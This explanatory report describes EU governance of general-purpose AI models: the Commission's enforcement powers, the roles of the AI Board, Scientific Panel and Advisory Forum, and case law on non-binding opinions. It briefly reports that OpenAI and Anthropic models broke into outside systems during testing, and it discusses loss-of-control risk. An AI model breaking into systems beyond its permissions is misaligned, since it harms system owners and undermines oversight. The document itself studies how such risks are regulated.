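# What advisory bodies for general-purpose AI can achieve through recommendations, opinions and codes

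## Who advises, who decides, and what each may issue

Advisory bodies for general-purpose AI are groups of scientists, officials or outside organisations that study the most versatile AI models and advise governments or companies on them. Most of these bodies cannot issue binding orders. The United Kingdom, the United States and the United Nations each have one. The European Union has three, which work under the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes the binding decisions about general-purpose models in the EU and supervises the models through its AI Office.

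### Models, providers and systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. ChatGPT is one such product. The model inside it produces the answers, and the same model may also run a coding assistant or a bank's help line. The legal definition in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires "significant generality" and competence at many distinct tasks. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

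The provider is the company that develops a model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free. The location of its head office does not matter, because the rules apply to every provider that places a model on the EU market, according to the European Commission's published answers to common questions. The large American developers therefore fall under the Act, as do European ones such as Mistral AI.

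Legislators tied systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And the harm must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples that include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

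Every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information about the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of models with systemic risk must also deal with the large-scale harms just listed.

### Why the regulator asks outsiders

The standard for systemic risk changes over time because a model counts as high-impact by comparison with the best models of the day. Somebody therefore has to keep measuring what those models can do. The Commission can also designate further models as posing systemic risk, on criteria such as tests of their capabilities, the number of their users and their access to tools. Counting users is routine, but finding out whether a model can plan an attack on a power grid takes people who know both power grids and models, and few of them work for regulators.

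The AI Office is small for the job. It had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Earlier in the year, after revelations about Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, the Commission's vice-president for tech sovereignty and security, Henna Virkkunen, was asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Agence Europe reported that part of her answer concerned help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to which Anthropic had offered access to the model.

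EU legislators had foreseen the gap. In *Recital 151*, part of the AI Act's statement of reasons, they called for a panel of independent experts to support enforcement, "in particular the monitoring activities of the AI Office". The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and his name also appears on the Panel's list of members.

Outside experts add knowledge to such an office but little to its capacity to handle cases. Staff still have to read each warning, check it against the provider's documents and write a decision that will hold up in court. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early use of the new powers, said about 35 people were working on enforcement and told Soares that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend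 on the EU budget for 2027.

### Who can bind

The Commission can demand documents and answers from a provider, evaluate its model, require it to take measures, and fine it. The AI Office does the daily work, but it is part of the Commission, not a separate agency, and the Act's references to the AI Office legally refer to the Commission. The Commission therefore imposes any fine that results from an AI Office investigation.

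The Act calls most of these powers "requests", which is misleading because a provider can be fined for refusing. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may also request measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Under *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million; for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is €300 million. The same ceiling applies to a provider that withholds access to its model or gives misleading answers. The provider may see the preliminary findings and reply to them before the Commission decides, and the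 Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers are new, and the order in which the parts of the system came into being matters for judging it:

- On 2 August 2025 the duties of providers of general-purpose models began to apply.
- On 1 June 2026 the Commission announced its appointments to the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, two of the three EU advisory bodies.
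- On 2 August 2026 the Commission's powers of enforcement over those providers began.
- On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information.

For a year, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. According to EUbusiness, the AI Office was to work closely with providers during that year and help them comply. Virkkunen said that requests for information and access to models "will become mandatory" in August 2026. Until then the AI Office, roughly like the advisory bodies now, could ask and explain but depended on others' goodwill.

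The Commission first used its new powers to question more than 30 companies, which it did not name, and its spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The letters came after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had broken into outside systems during testing. The letters did not open a formal investigation, though one may follow. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, considers their title, "Simple request for information", too modest and reports that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires such a letter to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines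 for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

### One institution, two kinds of power

The AI Office prepares fines, but it also works by persuasion. In July 2025 it and the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that details ways to meet the Act's duties. The Commission followed it on 18 July 2025 with guidelines on which models and companies those duties cover, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also describes the AI Pact as a voluntary initiative that invites companies to comply with the key obligations. Before the AI Office makes a formal demand, it may open a "structured dialogue", in effect a negotiation, with the provider.

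Non-binding instruments carry more weight when the institution issuing them can also impose fines. A provider can learn from the Commission's guidelines how the body that would enforce the law against it interprets that law, and would be foolish to treat them as just another opinion. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers during the dialogue to reduce a risk, the Act also lets the Commission make that commitment binding by decision and close the matter. The provider is then bound by terms it chose, or at least agreed to. None of the advisory bodies has a comparable power.

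### Who can only advise

The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state. Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, each representative serves a three-year term, renewable once, and one of them chairs the Board. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it runs the secretariat and prepares the agenda, so the institution the Board advises influences what the Board discusses. The Board may issue recommendations and written opinions at the Commission's request or on its own initiative, according to the text of the Act in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

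The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it. The European Commission describes the Panel's main tasks as warning the AI Office of systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate models, and supporting market surveillance authorities. On 9 October 2026 the Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and AI systems that improve themselves. If the Panel needs a provider's documents for its work, it has to ask the Commission to demand them.

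The Advisory Forum is the largest of the three bodies and has the most varied membership. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applications by companies, academics and civil society groups. Five organisations have permanent seats: ENISA, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and three European standards bodies. Under the European Commission's *Article 67*, the Forum prepares opinions and recommendations "at the request of the Board or the Commission". Unlike the Board, it has no express right to issue them on its own initiative. The only document it issues regularly is an annual report, which must be public.

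The Commission selects most of the people who advise it. It appointed the whole Panel and all of the Forum except the five permanent members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Those five hold their seats under the Act, and national governments choose the Board's members.

### Five instruments

To keep the terms apart, suppose a provider has released a model, and researchers discover that it can break into hospital networks with very little human help.

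The AI Board might call on all national authorities to warn their hospitals and to use the same test for such models. This would be a recommendation, a statement of what someone should do that creates no legal duty to do it. An authority that ignored it might still have to explain why if a hospital's systems failed.

The Commission might ask the Advisory Forum whether a draft security standard would have caught the problem. The Forum's written answer would be an opinion, which is a body's formal view on a question. An opinion need not include a call for action, and it does not bind the addressee unless a law makes it binding.

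A qualified alert is a narrower tool, a reasoned warning backed by a majority of the Scientific Panel. The Panel may send one to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk. The European Commission's *Article 90* also allows an alert where a model appears to meet the legal conditions for systemic risk. In the hospital case, the Panel would name the model and give its grounds, and the AI Office would then decide whether to act.

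A code of practice sets out detailed ways to meet legal duties. Our provider may have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice long before anyone tested its model on a hospital. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are among the signatories; Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

Finally, the Commission might require the provider to withdraw the model from the EU market. This order is binding, whatever the Act calls it, because the provider must obey or face a fine.

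### The bodies side by side

The most relevant bodies outside the EU are the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The first two are government bodies that evaluate AI models with the developers' agreement. They have closer access to models than most advisers do, but a developer can decline, whereas the Commission can fine a provider that refuses it access to a model. The UN panel assesses published evidence for governments.

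| Body | Who appoints its members or staff | Whom it addresses | What it may issue | Can it compel anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, acting through the AI Office | The Commission | Providers | Requests for information, requests for measures, fines; also guidelines and codes | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Board (EU) | Member states, one representative each | The Commission and member states | Recommendations and written opinions | No |
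| Scientific Panel (EU) | The Commission | The AI Office and national authorities | Qualified alerts; advice on classifying and evaluating models | No, but it may ask the Commission to demand information |
| Advisory Forum (EU) | The Commission, apart from five permanent seats | The Commission and the AI Board | Opinions, recommendations and written contributions on request; an annual report | No |
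| UK AI Security Institute | The UK government | Ministers, developers and the public | Test findings and research reports | No |
| CAISI (US) | The US Department of Commerce | Federal agencies and developers | Test findings and voluntary guidance | No |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN) | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | UN member states | Reports on the scientific evidence | No |

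## The legal weight of opinions and recommendations

Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the legal acts that EU institutions can adopt. Regulations, directives and decisions are binding in different ways, but "recommendations and opinions shall have no binding force".

The AI Board's opinions rank lower still. Article 288 concerns institutions such as the Commission and the Parliament, and the Board is not one of them, so its opinions have only the force that the AI Act gives them. Non-binding acts can still have legal consequences, through court rulings or through clauses that specify how seriously an authority must take advice.

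### What judges do with acts that do not bind

Salvatore Grimaldi, an Italian who had worked in Belgium, sought compensation from the Belgian fund for occupational diseases for a condition that permanently bends the fingers. The condition was not on Belgium's list of occupational diseases. Two Commission recommendations from the 1960s had urged member states to compensate workers more broadly, and a Brussels labour court asked whether Grimaldi could rely on them.

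In its 1989 judgment in *Grimaldi* (C-322/88), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a recommendation creates no rights that a person can enforce, but that national courts must take recommendations into consideration when they decide cases. This applies especially where a recommendation clarifies national rules that implement it or supplements binding EU law. A recommendation can therefore lead a judge to choose one of two plausible readings of a vague legal term, but it cannot create a duty that is absent from binding law.

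In *Balgarska Narodna Banka* (C-501/18, 2021), the Court extended this reasoning from the Commission to an EU agency, holding that a national court had to consider a recommendation by the European Banking Authority. Nobody has yet tested whether it also covers recommendations by the AI Board. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". If the Board recommended a particular security test, a hospital suing such a provider could at least argue that the judge should consider that recommendation. Such cases may be rare, since only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

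Advice is hard to challenge directly in court, as a dispute about online gambling shows. In 2014 the Commission recommended ways for member states to protect people who gamble online. Belgium thought the Commission had no power to harmonise gambling rules, even through a non-binding text, and asked the EU courts to annul the recommendation. In *Belgium v Commission* (C-16/16 P, 2018), the Court of Justice held the action inadmissible. The treaty excludes recommendations from this kind of review, and the Court makes an exception only for a text that is a recommendation in name but a binding act in content. It described the Commission's power to issue recommendations as one "to exhort and to persuade".

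Michal Bobek, the Advocate General who advised the Court in that case, had argued for wider review because a recommendation can have legal effects without being binding. The Court still allows national courts to ask it whether a recommendation is valid, if the answer matters to a case before them. In the Bulgarian case, the Court found the banking authority's recommendation partly invalid.

Companies face the same barrier. In April 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's action against an opinion by Europe's privacy regulators because the opinion had no binding effect on Meta. The opinion concerned "consent or pay" advertising, in which users either accept tracking or pay a fee. An AI provider that objected to an AI Board opinion would probably have to wait until the Commission acted on it and then challenge the Commission's decision.

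A non-binding text can constrain the body that issued it more than the people it addresses. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a price-fixing cartel case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons that respect equal treatment. Providers of general-purpose models can therefore cite the Commission's guidelines on those models against it if it departs from them. The AI Board's advice gives them a much weaker argument, because the Commission never promised to follow it.

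### "Utmost account"

Legislators can give advice more weight without making it binding. EU laws usually do this by requiring an authority to take "utmost account" of an opinion or recommendation.

A duty to take utmost account of a recommendation can come close to a presumption in favour of following it, as a Court of Justice case about telephone charges shows (*KPN*, C-28/15, 2016). The Commission had recommended a method for calculating what one phone company may charge another for connecting a call. EU law required national regulators to take utmost account of such recommendations and to give the Commission reasons if they did not follow them. The Dutch regulator followed the method, and phone companies sued. The Court held that a national court could depart from the recommendation only if the facts of the individual case required it, such as the particular features of the Dutch market,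 and not because of a general preference for another method.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put this formula into four provisions of the AI Act.

| Provision | Whose view counts | Who must take utmost account of it | Subject | What the deciding authority must also do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50(7) | AI Board | Commission | Whether codes on labelling AI-generated content are adequate | Assess the codes under the procedure in Article 56(6) |
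| Article 56(6) | AI Board | Commission | Whether codes for general-purpose models cover providers' duties | Publish its assessment |
| Article 72(3) | AI Board | Commission | Guidance on monitoring high-risk AI systems after release | Adopt the guidance by 2 September 2027 |
| Article 75(2a) | A national market surveillance authority | AI Office | Suspected breaches involving AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Reply within four months, with reasons if it will not act |

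Only Article 56(6) deals directly with general-purpose models, and its amendment somewhat reduced the AI Board's role. Under the original Act, the AI Office and the Board assessed the codes together. That is why, when the Commission found the general-purpose code adequate in 2025, it noted that the Board would issue a separate assessment, as Digital Policy Alert reported. Now the Commission assesses the codes and the Board gives an opinion, although the two still jointly monitor whether signatories achieve a code's objectives.

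The clause on national authorities is the strongest of the four. If the Dutch authority suspects that a chatbot breaks the rules, and the chatbot's provider also developed the model inside it, the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request, which the Office must answer by a fixed date. By contrast, Article 56(6) does not require the Commission to tell the AI Board why it departs from the Board's opinion on a code. A court might still demand reasons, following the logic of the telephone case, but the Dutch judges in that case were reviewing a national regulator under a law that expressly required reasons.

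### How an AI Board opinion comes about

Article 66 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Tasks of the Board*, makes the Board an adviser to the Commission and the member states. The Board may advise on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, comment on codes of practice and guidelines, and give the Commission opinions on the Scientific Panel's qualified alerts. It may also suggest changes to the list of high-risk uses, and it is supposed to help companies and authorities reach a common understanding of the Act's concepts.

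None of these tasks lets the Board address a recommendation to a developer. A provider may well change its practices after reading an opinion meant for the Commission, but that is not the opinion's purpose.

The procedure is the same whether the Commission requests an opinion or the Board starts one itself. In its rules of procedure, the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024), to use its full name, set out the steps:

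1. The AI Office drafts the agenda with the chair. If at least three member states give reasons for adding an item, the Office "should" add it, and the members can still change the agenda when the meeting opens.
2. The Office sends the draft opinion to the members at least seven days before the meeting, or three days in urgent cases.
3. The members try to reach consensus. Any member can insist on a formal vote, in which each state has one vote and a simple majority of all members, 14 of 27, decides.
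4. Alternatively, the members vote in writing, with at least five working days to answer. Silence counts as agreement.

The written procedure makes it fairly easy to adopt an opinion. A text can pass even if most governments never reply to the email. Opponents need a majority either to vote it down or to force a discussion at a meeting.

The AI Office's influence goes beyond the agenda, because it also chairs the sub-groups, where much of the drafting happens, and writes the minutes. A determined group of governments could still push through an opinion the Office disliked, because a simple majority can call a meeting and set its agenda. But few governments have staff who know frontier models well enough to write such an opinion from scratch. At the Board's third meeting, members spoke of limited resources and difficulty finding technical experts, according to the minutes in the European Commission's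 *AI Board meeting* (2025).

Article 66 requires nothing more once the Board has voted on an opinion. The Commission has no deadline to reply and does not have to give reasons or publish the opinion. Only the "utmost account" clauses impose any further duty on it. Under the 2026 amendment, national authorities should take the Board's advice into account "as appropriate" when they issue their own guidance, which leaves them wide discretion.

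The amendment also gives the Board its first duty to make recommendations. The Board "shall adopt recommendations" on AI literacy, the skills people need to use AI sensibly, to help the Commission and governments promote it. The subject is worthwhile but only loosely related to the risks of the most capable models.

### What the AI Board has said about general-purpose AI

The Board met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026. The European Commission lists six documents that the Board endorsed in that period. Three concern technical standards, one explains how the AI Act fits with the rules on medical devices, and one assesses the code on labelling AI-generated content. The only document devoted to general-purpose models, from August 2025, confirmed that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was adequate.

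The Board had discussed that code well before endorsing it. In December 2024, the chairs and vice-chairs of the groups drafting the code presented their progress to members, according to the European Commission. The third draft was ready by March 2025. According to the minutes, members welcomed its recent changes, but several wanted more consultation of member states and more time for it. The AI Office then arranged a briefing on the draft for the Board and its sub-group on general-purpose AI.

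These minutes do not show which government wanted what, or whether any sentence of the code changed as a result. One member brought up the level of detail in the minutes, and the Board agreed that members who wanted their position recorded would have to say so when they spoke.

So far the Board has worked mainly as a place where governments hear about drafts and comment on them. The European Commission reported in March 2026 that member states had sent contributions to the code on AI-generated content through the Board, and that the drafters had worked them into the second version. This kind of influence may matter more than a formal opinion because it comes while the text can still be changed, but outsiders can hardly measure it.

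Once the Commission had enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the Board soon began discussing enforcement. On 17 September 2026, a few weeks after the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, the members discussed the Commission's enforcement work and its new plan on cybersecurity and AI, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). In November they reviewed recent advances in AI capabilities, incidents, and the automation of AI research, and heard from the chair of the Scientific Panel and a co-chair of the Advisory Forum. The European Commission's account of the November meeting, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), mentions no opinion or recommendation on a general-purpose model.

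The Board did endorse new rules of procedure there. Its members will elect a chair for two years instead of passing the job, usually for six months, to whichever country holds the EU Council presidency. A longer term might help the Board see an opinion through from first draft to follow-up. The first meeting under the new rules should take place in March 2027.

### Opinion 28/2024 on AI models

Privacy law offers a better example of what an opinion can do. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) consists mainly of the heads of the EU's national privacy regulators, which enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Artificial intelligence*, the EDPB's list of its documents on the subject, dates its Opinion 28/2024 to 18 December 2024.

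Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked for the opinion in September 2024. Many large American technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads on their cases for the whole EU. It asked whether a model trained on personal data itself counts as personal data, how a company could justify developing and using a model on the ground of "legitimate interest", and what happens to a model if its training broke the law.

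The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so its reach over AI models depends on whether they are anonymous. Developers could argue that a finished model contains only numbers, but researchers have got models to reproduce text from their training data, including contact details. The EDPB refused to give a general answer. It wrote that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood that somebody could extract that data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that a user could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to get the data, and the company must document its case, for example with results from simulated attacks on the model.

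Legitimate interest matters because nobody can realistically ask everyone whose words appear on the internet for consent. It allows a company to use personal data without consent if it passes a test in three steps. The EDPB confirmed that AI developers can use this ground and explained how to apply the test:

- The company needs a lawful interest that it can state clearly and that is real rather than speculative. A chatbot that assists users can qualify.
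- It must need the data for that purpose. If a less intrusive method would do, or a smaller amount of data, the company fails the test.
- People's rights must not outweigh the interest. Here it matters whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data. Safeguards can help to tip the balance, such as an easy way to object or the removal of names before training.

The EDPB treats unlawfully trained models differently depending on whether they still contain personal data. If a model does, the original breach may make its later use unlawful, and a company that deploys someone else's model should check how it was trained. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation. Regulators may still punish the original breach, and the EDPB noted that they can even order a company to delete a model.

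### What followed for Meta

Meta announced in spring 2024 that it would train its AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta paused the plan in June 2024 after the Irish regulator asked it to wait. The request for an opinion came less than three months later.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with the training and said the EDPB's opinion had confirmed that its original approach was lawful. In a May statement, the Irish regulator listed changes Meta had made on its recommendation, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more time for users to object. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May after a summary examination, citing the EDPB's opinion and accepting legitimate interest as a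 legal ground. Training began a few days later.

The pause came six months before the opinion and followed a request from a regulator that could fine Meta, so the opinion did not cause it. The EDPB set out general tests and did not judge any company's project, so the opinion did not approve Meta's plan, although Meta suggested that it had. It is less clear whether the opinion led to the simpler objection form. The EDPB had recommended safeguards of that sort, but the Irish regulator was negotiating with Meta before the opinion came out and might have obtained the form without it.

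The opinion's clearest effect was to give regulators and judges a common test, which the Cologne court used. The opinion was probably also one of the conditions for the restart. If the EDPB had ruled out legitimate interest for AI training, Meta would most likely have needed its users' consent, and the Irish regulator could hardly have let the plan proceed. Meta's commercial plans and the Irish regulator's review determined when and how the restart happened.

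Unlike the AI Board, the EDPB can also issue binding decisions. If a national regulator does not follow an EDPB opinion, other regulators or the Commission can bring the matter back to the EDPB, which can then issue a binding decision, normally by a two-thirds majority. The EDPB had already overruled the Irish regulator in 2022, rejecting its view that Meta could base personalised advertising on its contract with users, and the regulator went on to fine Meta €390 million. Asking for an opinion in 2024 allowed the Irish regulator to find out what other regulators thought before it made a decision.

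### Japan's law without fines

Japan relies far more on advice. Its parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the Act took full effect that September. It set up an AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to draw up a basic plan for AI. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights and interests. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information. Under the Act, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but they face no fine if they refuse.

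Other Japanese laws still bind AI companies, including those on privacy, copyright and crime. The Act adds a legal basis for the government to investigate a new kind of harm and recommend what companies should do before anyone has agreed on a rule. Its supporters can reasonably say that this suits a technology that changes faster than parliaments legislate. However, the Act itself does little to deter a company with a strong commercial reason from refusing.

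Japanese officials have long governed by non-binding requests, which lawyers call administrative guidance. The practice grew so powerful that courts and legislators restricted it. In a 1985 Supreme Court case, Tokyo officials had urged a builder to settle with neighbours who objected to a block of flats in the Shinagawa district, and had withheld his building approval in the meantime. The Court held that they could delay approval while the builder was willing to negotiate, but that further delay was in principle unlawful once he had clearly refused.

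The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 turned this into general rules. Following guidance is voluntary, and officials may not treat anyone worse for declining. An official with licensing power must not hint at using it to force compliance if they cannot or do not intend to use it. The recipient can ask for the guidance in writing, with its purpose and the name of the official responsible.

These limits protect companies from disguised orders, but they also remove much of what made guidance effective. The builder in Shinagawa listened to the officials partly because he needed their approval, whereas an AI developer does not need a licence to release a model in Japan. The government can appeal to the developer's concern for its reputation or its wish for good relations with a large customer. It can also point out that parliament might pass a stricter law, but if companies listen only for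 that reason, the advice depends on the threat of legislation.

### Advice with a threat behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a theory on this observation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion at the broad base. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to fines and criminal penalties, and finally to revoking the company's licence at the tip. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

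Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies differ in their willingness to comply, and that regulators cannot easily tell them apart. Punishing a company that wants to comply breeds resentment and wastes money, while endless persuasion invites a cynical company to cheat. A regulator that starts with persuasion and escalates only when it has to can deal with both. Most cases should then end with persuasion, because everyone can see the harshest sanctions the regulator could use. Ayres and Braithwaite called such a regulator a "benign big gun".

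Suppose that following a piece of advice would cost a provider €20 million, and ignoring it would cost €5 million in bad publicity. A provider that cares only about money would ignore the advice. But if the provider also faces a 10% chance of a €300 million fine for the underlying breach, ignoring the advice costs an expected €30 million more, and following it becomes cheaper. The possibility of a fine can therefore change the provider's decision even if the regulator never imposes one.

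Political scientists describe a similar effect as the "shadow of hierarchy", a phrase associated with Fritz Scharpf. Companies and governments negotiate differently when they know the state could impose a result if talks fail. An industry may write a strict voluntary code to avoid a stricter law. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl describe the threat of legislation as one of the main reasons industries regulate themselves.

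The EU has built something close to a pyramid of enforcement powers for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office can begin with a simple request for information. The provider may decline to answer, but risks a fine if it answers falsely. The Office can then demand the information by formal decision and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. As with models, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before ordering changes. Fines and withdrawal of the system from the market are at the top of the pyramid.

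The AI Board can advise the authorities that enforce the rules but has no enforcement powers of its own. Its advice gains force when the Commission adopts it, and providers have little reason to fear an opinion that the Commission ignores. The EDPB can make binding decisions as well as give advice, which may explain why regulators take its opinions so seriously.

The main objection to the theory is that the threat it relies on is often not credible. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that regulators frequently lack the resources or political support to move up the pyramid. They also pointed out that a company may be responding to its competitors or its own culture rather than to the regulator, and that escalating one step at a time can be the wrong approach where a single failure would be catastrophic.

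A provider of general-purpose AI may release a new model before the AI Office has finished asking about the last one. The most severe sanction, taking a model off the market, is also hard to use on a popular model because it would hurt the many businesses that had built products on it, and the provider knows that. Ayres and Braithwaite addressed part of this problem when they argued that a regulator with only one drastic sanction will rarely dare to use it, and so needs plenty of smaller ones too. The Commission has the legal power to impose smaller sanctions, but providers have yet to see how severe a sanction it is willing to use.

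## How the EU Scientific Panel obtains information and triggers investigations

The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to use its powers but cannot use them itself. If 20 of its 60 members agree, the panel can request a provider's documents through the Commission, and if 31 agree, it can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out both procedures. In either case, the AI Office has two weeks to respond and may refuse.

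### Asking for a provider's documents

Suppose the AI Office has asked the Panel for advice on the hospital-hacking model from the earlier example. Outside researchers have published a few tests. The provider has run many more and kept the results to itself. Article 91(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission demand those results so that the Panel can do its work. The procedure has six steps:

1. The Commission consults the Panel's chair and appoints one member as rapporteur, who leads the task, and two more as contributors.
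2. The rapporteur writes a request that names all three experts and explains what they need and why.
3. At least one third of the members, 20 of 60, authorise the rapporteur to send it.
4. The AI Office examines whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking the provider's trade secrets into account.
5. If the request passes, the Office may prepare a decision, and the Commission then sends the provider a formal request for information.
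6. The Office gives the rapporteur secure access to the provider's answer.

The rapporteur must explain that the request is necessary, because a refusal would prevent the experts from doing their task, and proportionate, because it asks for no more than the task requires in amount, scope, detail and type. In the hospital case, a request for the results of the provider's cyberattack tests and a list of the safeguards that were on during those tests would probably qualify, but a demand for every safety test the provider has ever run would not. The request would also fail if the provider had already published the results, because the experts could read them without it.

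If the Office finds a request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must tell the Panel why. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions on them, so national governments can see whether it keeps refusing. The Panel cannot appeal, but the Regulation does not stop it from sending a narrower request.

The two-week deadline starts only on the day the Office has a complete request. If the Office asks the rapporteur for more information, the request counts as incomplete until the answer arrives. The deadline covers only the Office's decision. The Commission then sets a separate deadline for the provider in its letter, so the experts may wait much longer than two weeks for the test results.

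### Who may read the answer

Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the provider sends, and only for a limited time, which the Office can extend. The rapporteur must first sign a declaration to use the material only for the stated purpose and describe how the experts will keep it safe. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality, even though the Commission may already have the provider's answer.

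This creates a problem if the documents lead to an alert. At least 31 members must vote for an alert, and at least 28 of them will not have read the evidence. They have to rely on three colleagues, who may not pass on anything confidential, and scientists are usually reluctant to endorse data they have not seen.

The restriction is still sensible. Detailed results on how to attack a hospital are dangerous in themselves, and sixty people are more likely to leak them than three. A single leak would also give every provider a reason to resist the next request. The three experts could perhaps write a summary without confidential details for the other members, but leaving out those details may make it too vague to persuade anyone.

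Under the Regulation, members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative at any time, but only an officially appointed rapporteur can request a provider's documents, and the Commission does not have to appoint one. Without a rapporteur, the members must rely on published research and whatever people choose to tell them. They can also gather evidence at a hearing, though nobody has to attend. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may ask the Panel's secretariat to organise it, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded.

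### Sending a qualified alert

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. For the first ground, the Panel has to point to a particular model and a particular risk. The hospital model could qualify if hospitals in several countries run the kind of network it can break into, but a general fear that AI will make cyberattacks worse would not. The second ground applies whether or not anyone has found the model doing something dangerous.

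Suspicion is a deliberately low standard. The Panel cannot search a company's premises or question its staff, so it could hardly prove a risk before issuing an alert. The alert must still give reasons, name a contact at the provider and describe the relevant facts. The Panel may add other information, including what it has gathered on its own initiative.

An alert needs a simple majority of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. The Panel's rules of procedure may soften this by allowing votes in which silence counts as consent. The European Commission justified the majority requirement by the consequences that an alert could have for a provider. A provider could lose customers if news of an alert got out, whereas a request for documents only gives it some extra work.

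The Panel sends alerts through a secure online channel, where it can also correct or withdraw them. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to, it closes the alert. As with a request for documents, the Office can ask for more information, and the two weeks do not run until it receives the answer. The Regulation sets no limit on the number of questions and no penalty for missing the two-week deadline.

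The Office must inform the AI Board before it uses any of these powers. If it closes the alert, however, the Regulation does not require it to tell the Board or give the Panel its reasons. The Office must do both when it refuses a request for documents. This is odd, since an alert is the more serious step and requires eleven more votes. The Board may give its own opinion on an alert, but it might not know about the alert. The Panel's chair, who already speaks at Board meetings, could tell it.

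### What the Commission can do with an alert

The Commission can demand information, test the model or ask for measures. It does not have to take these steps in order, but some depend on others.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the provider's documentation or further information | It needs the information to assess compliance, or the Panel has justified a request |
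| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts | It has consulted the AI Board, and either the provider's information is insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Request compliance, measures against a risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The request must be necessary and appropriate; measures against a systemic risk also require an evaluation that has raised serious concern |

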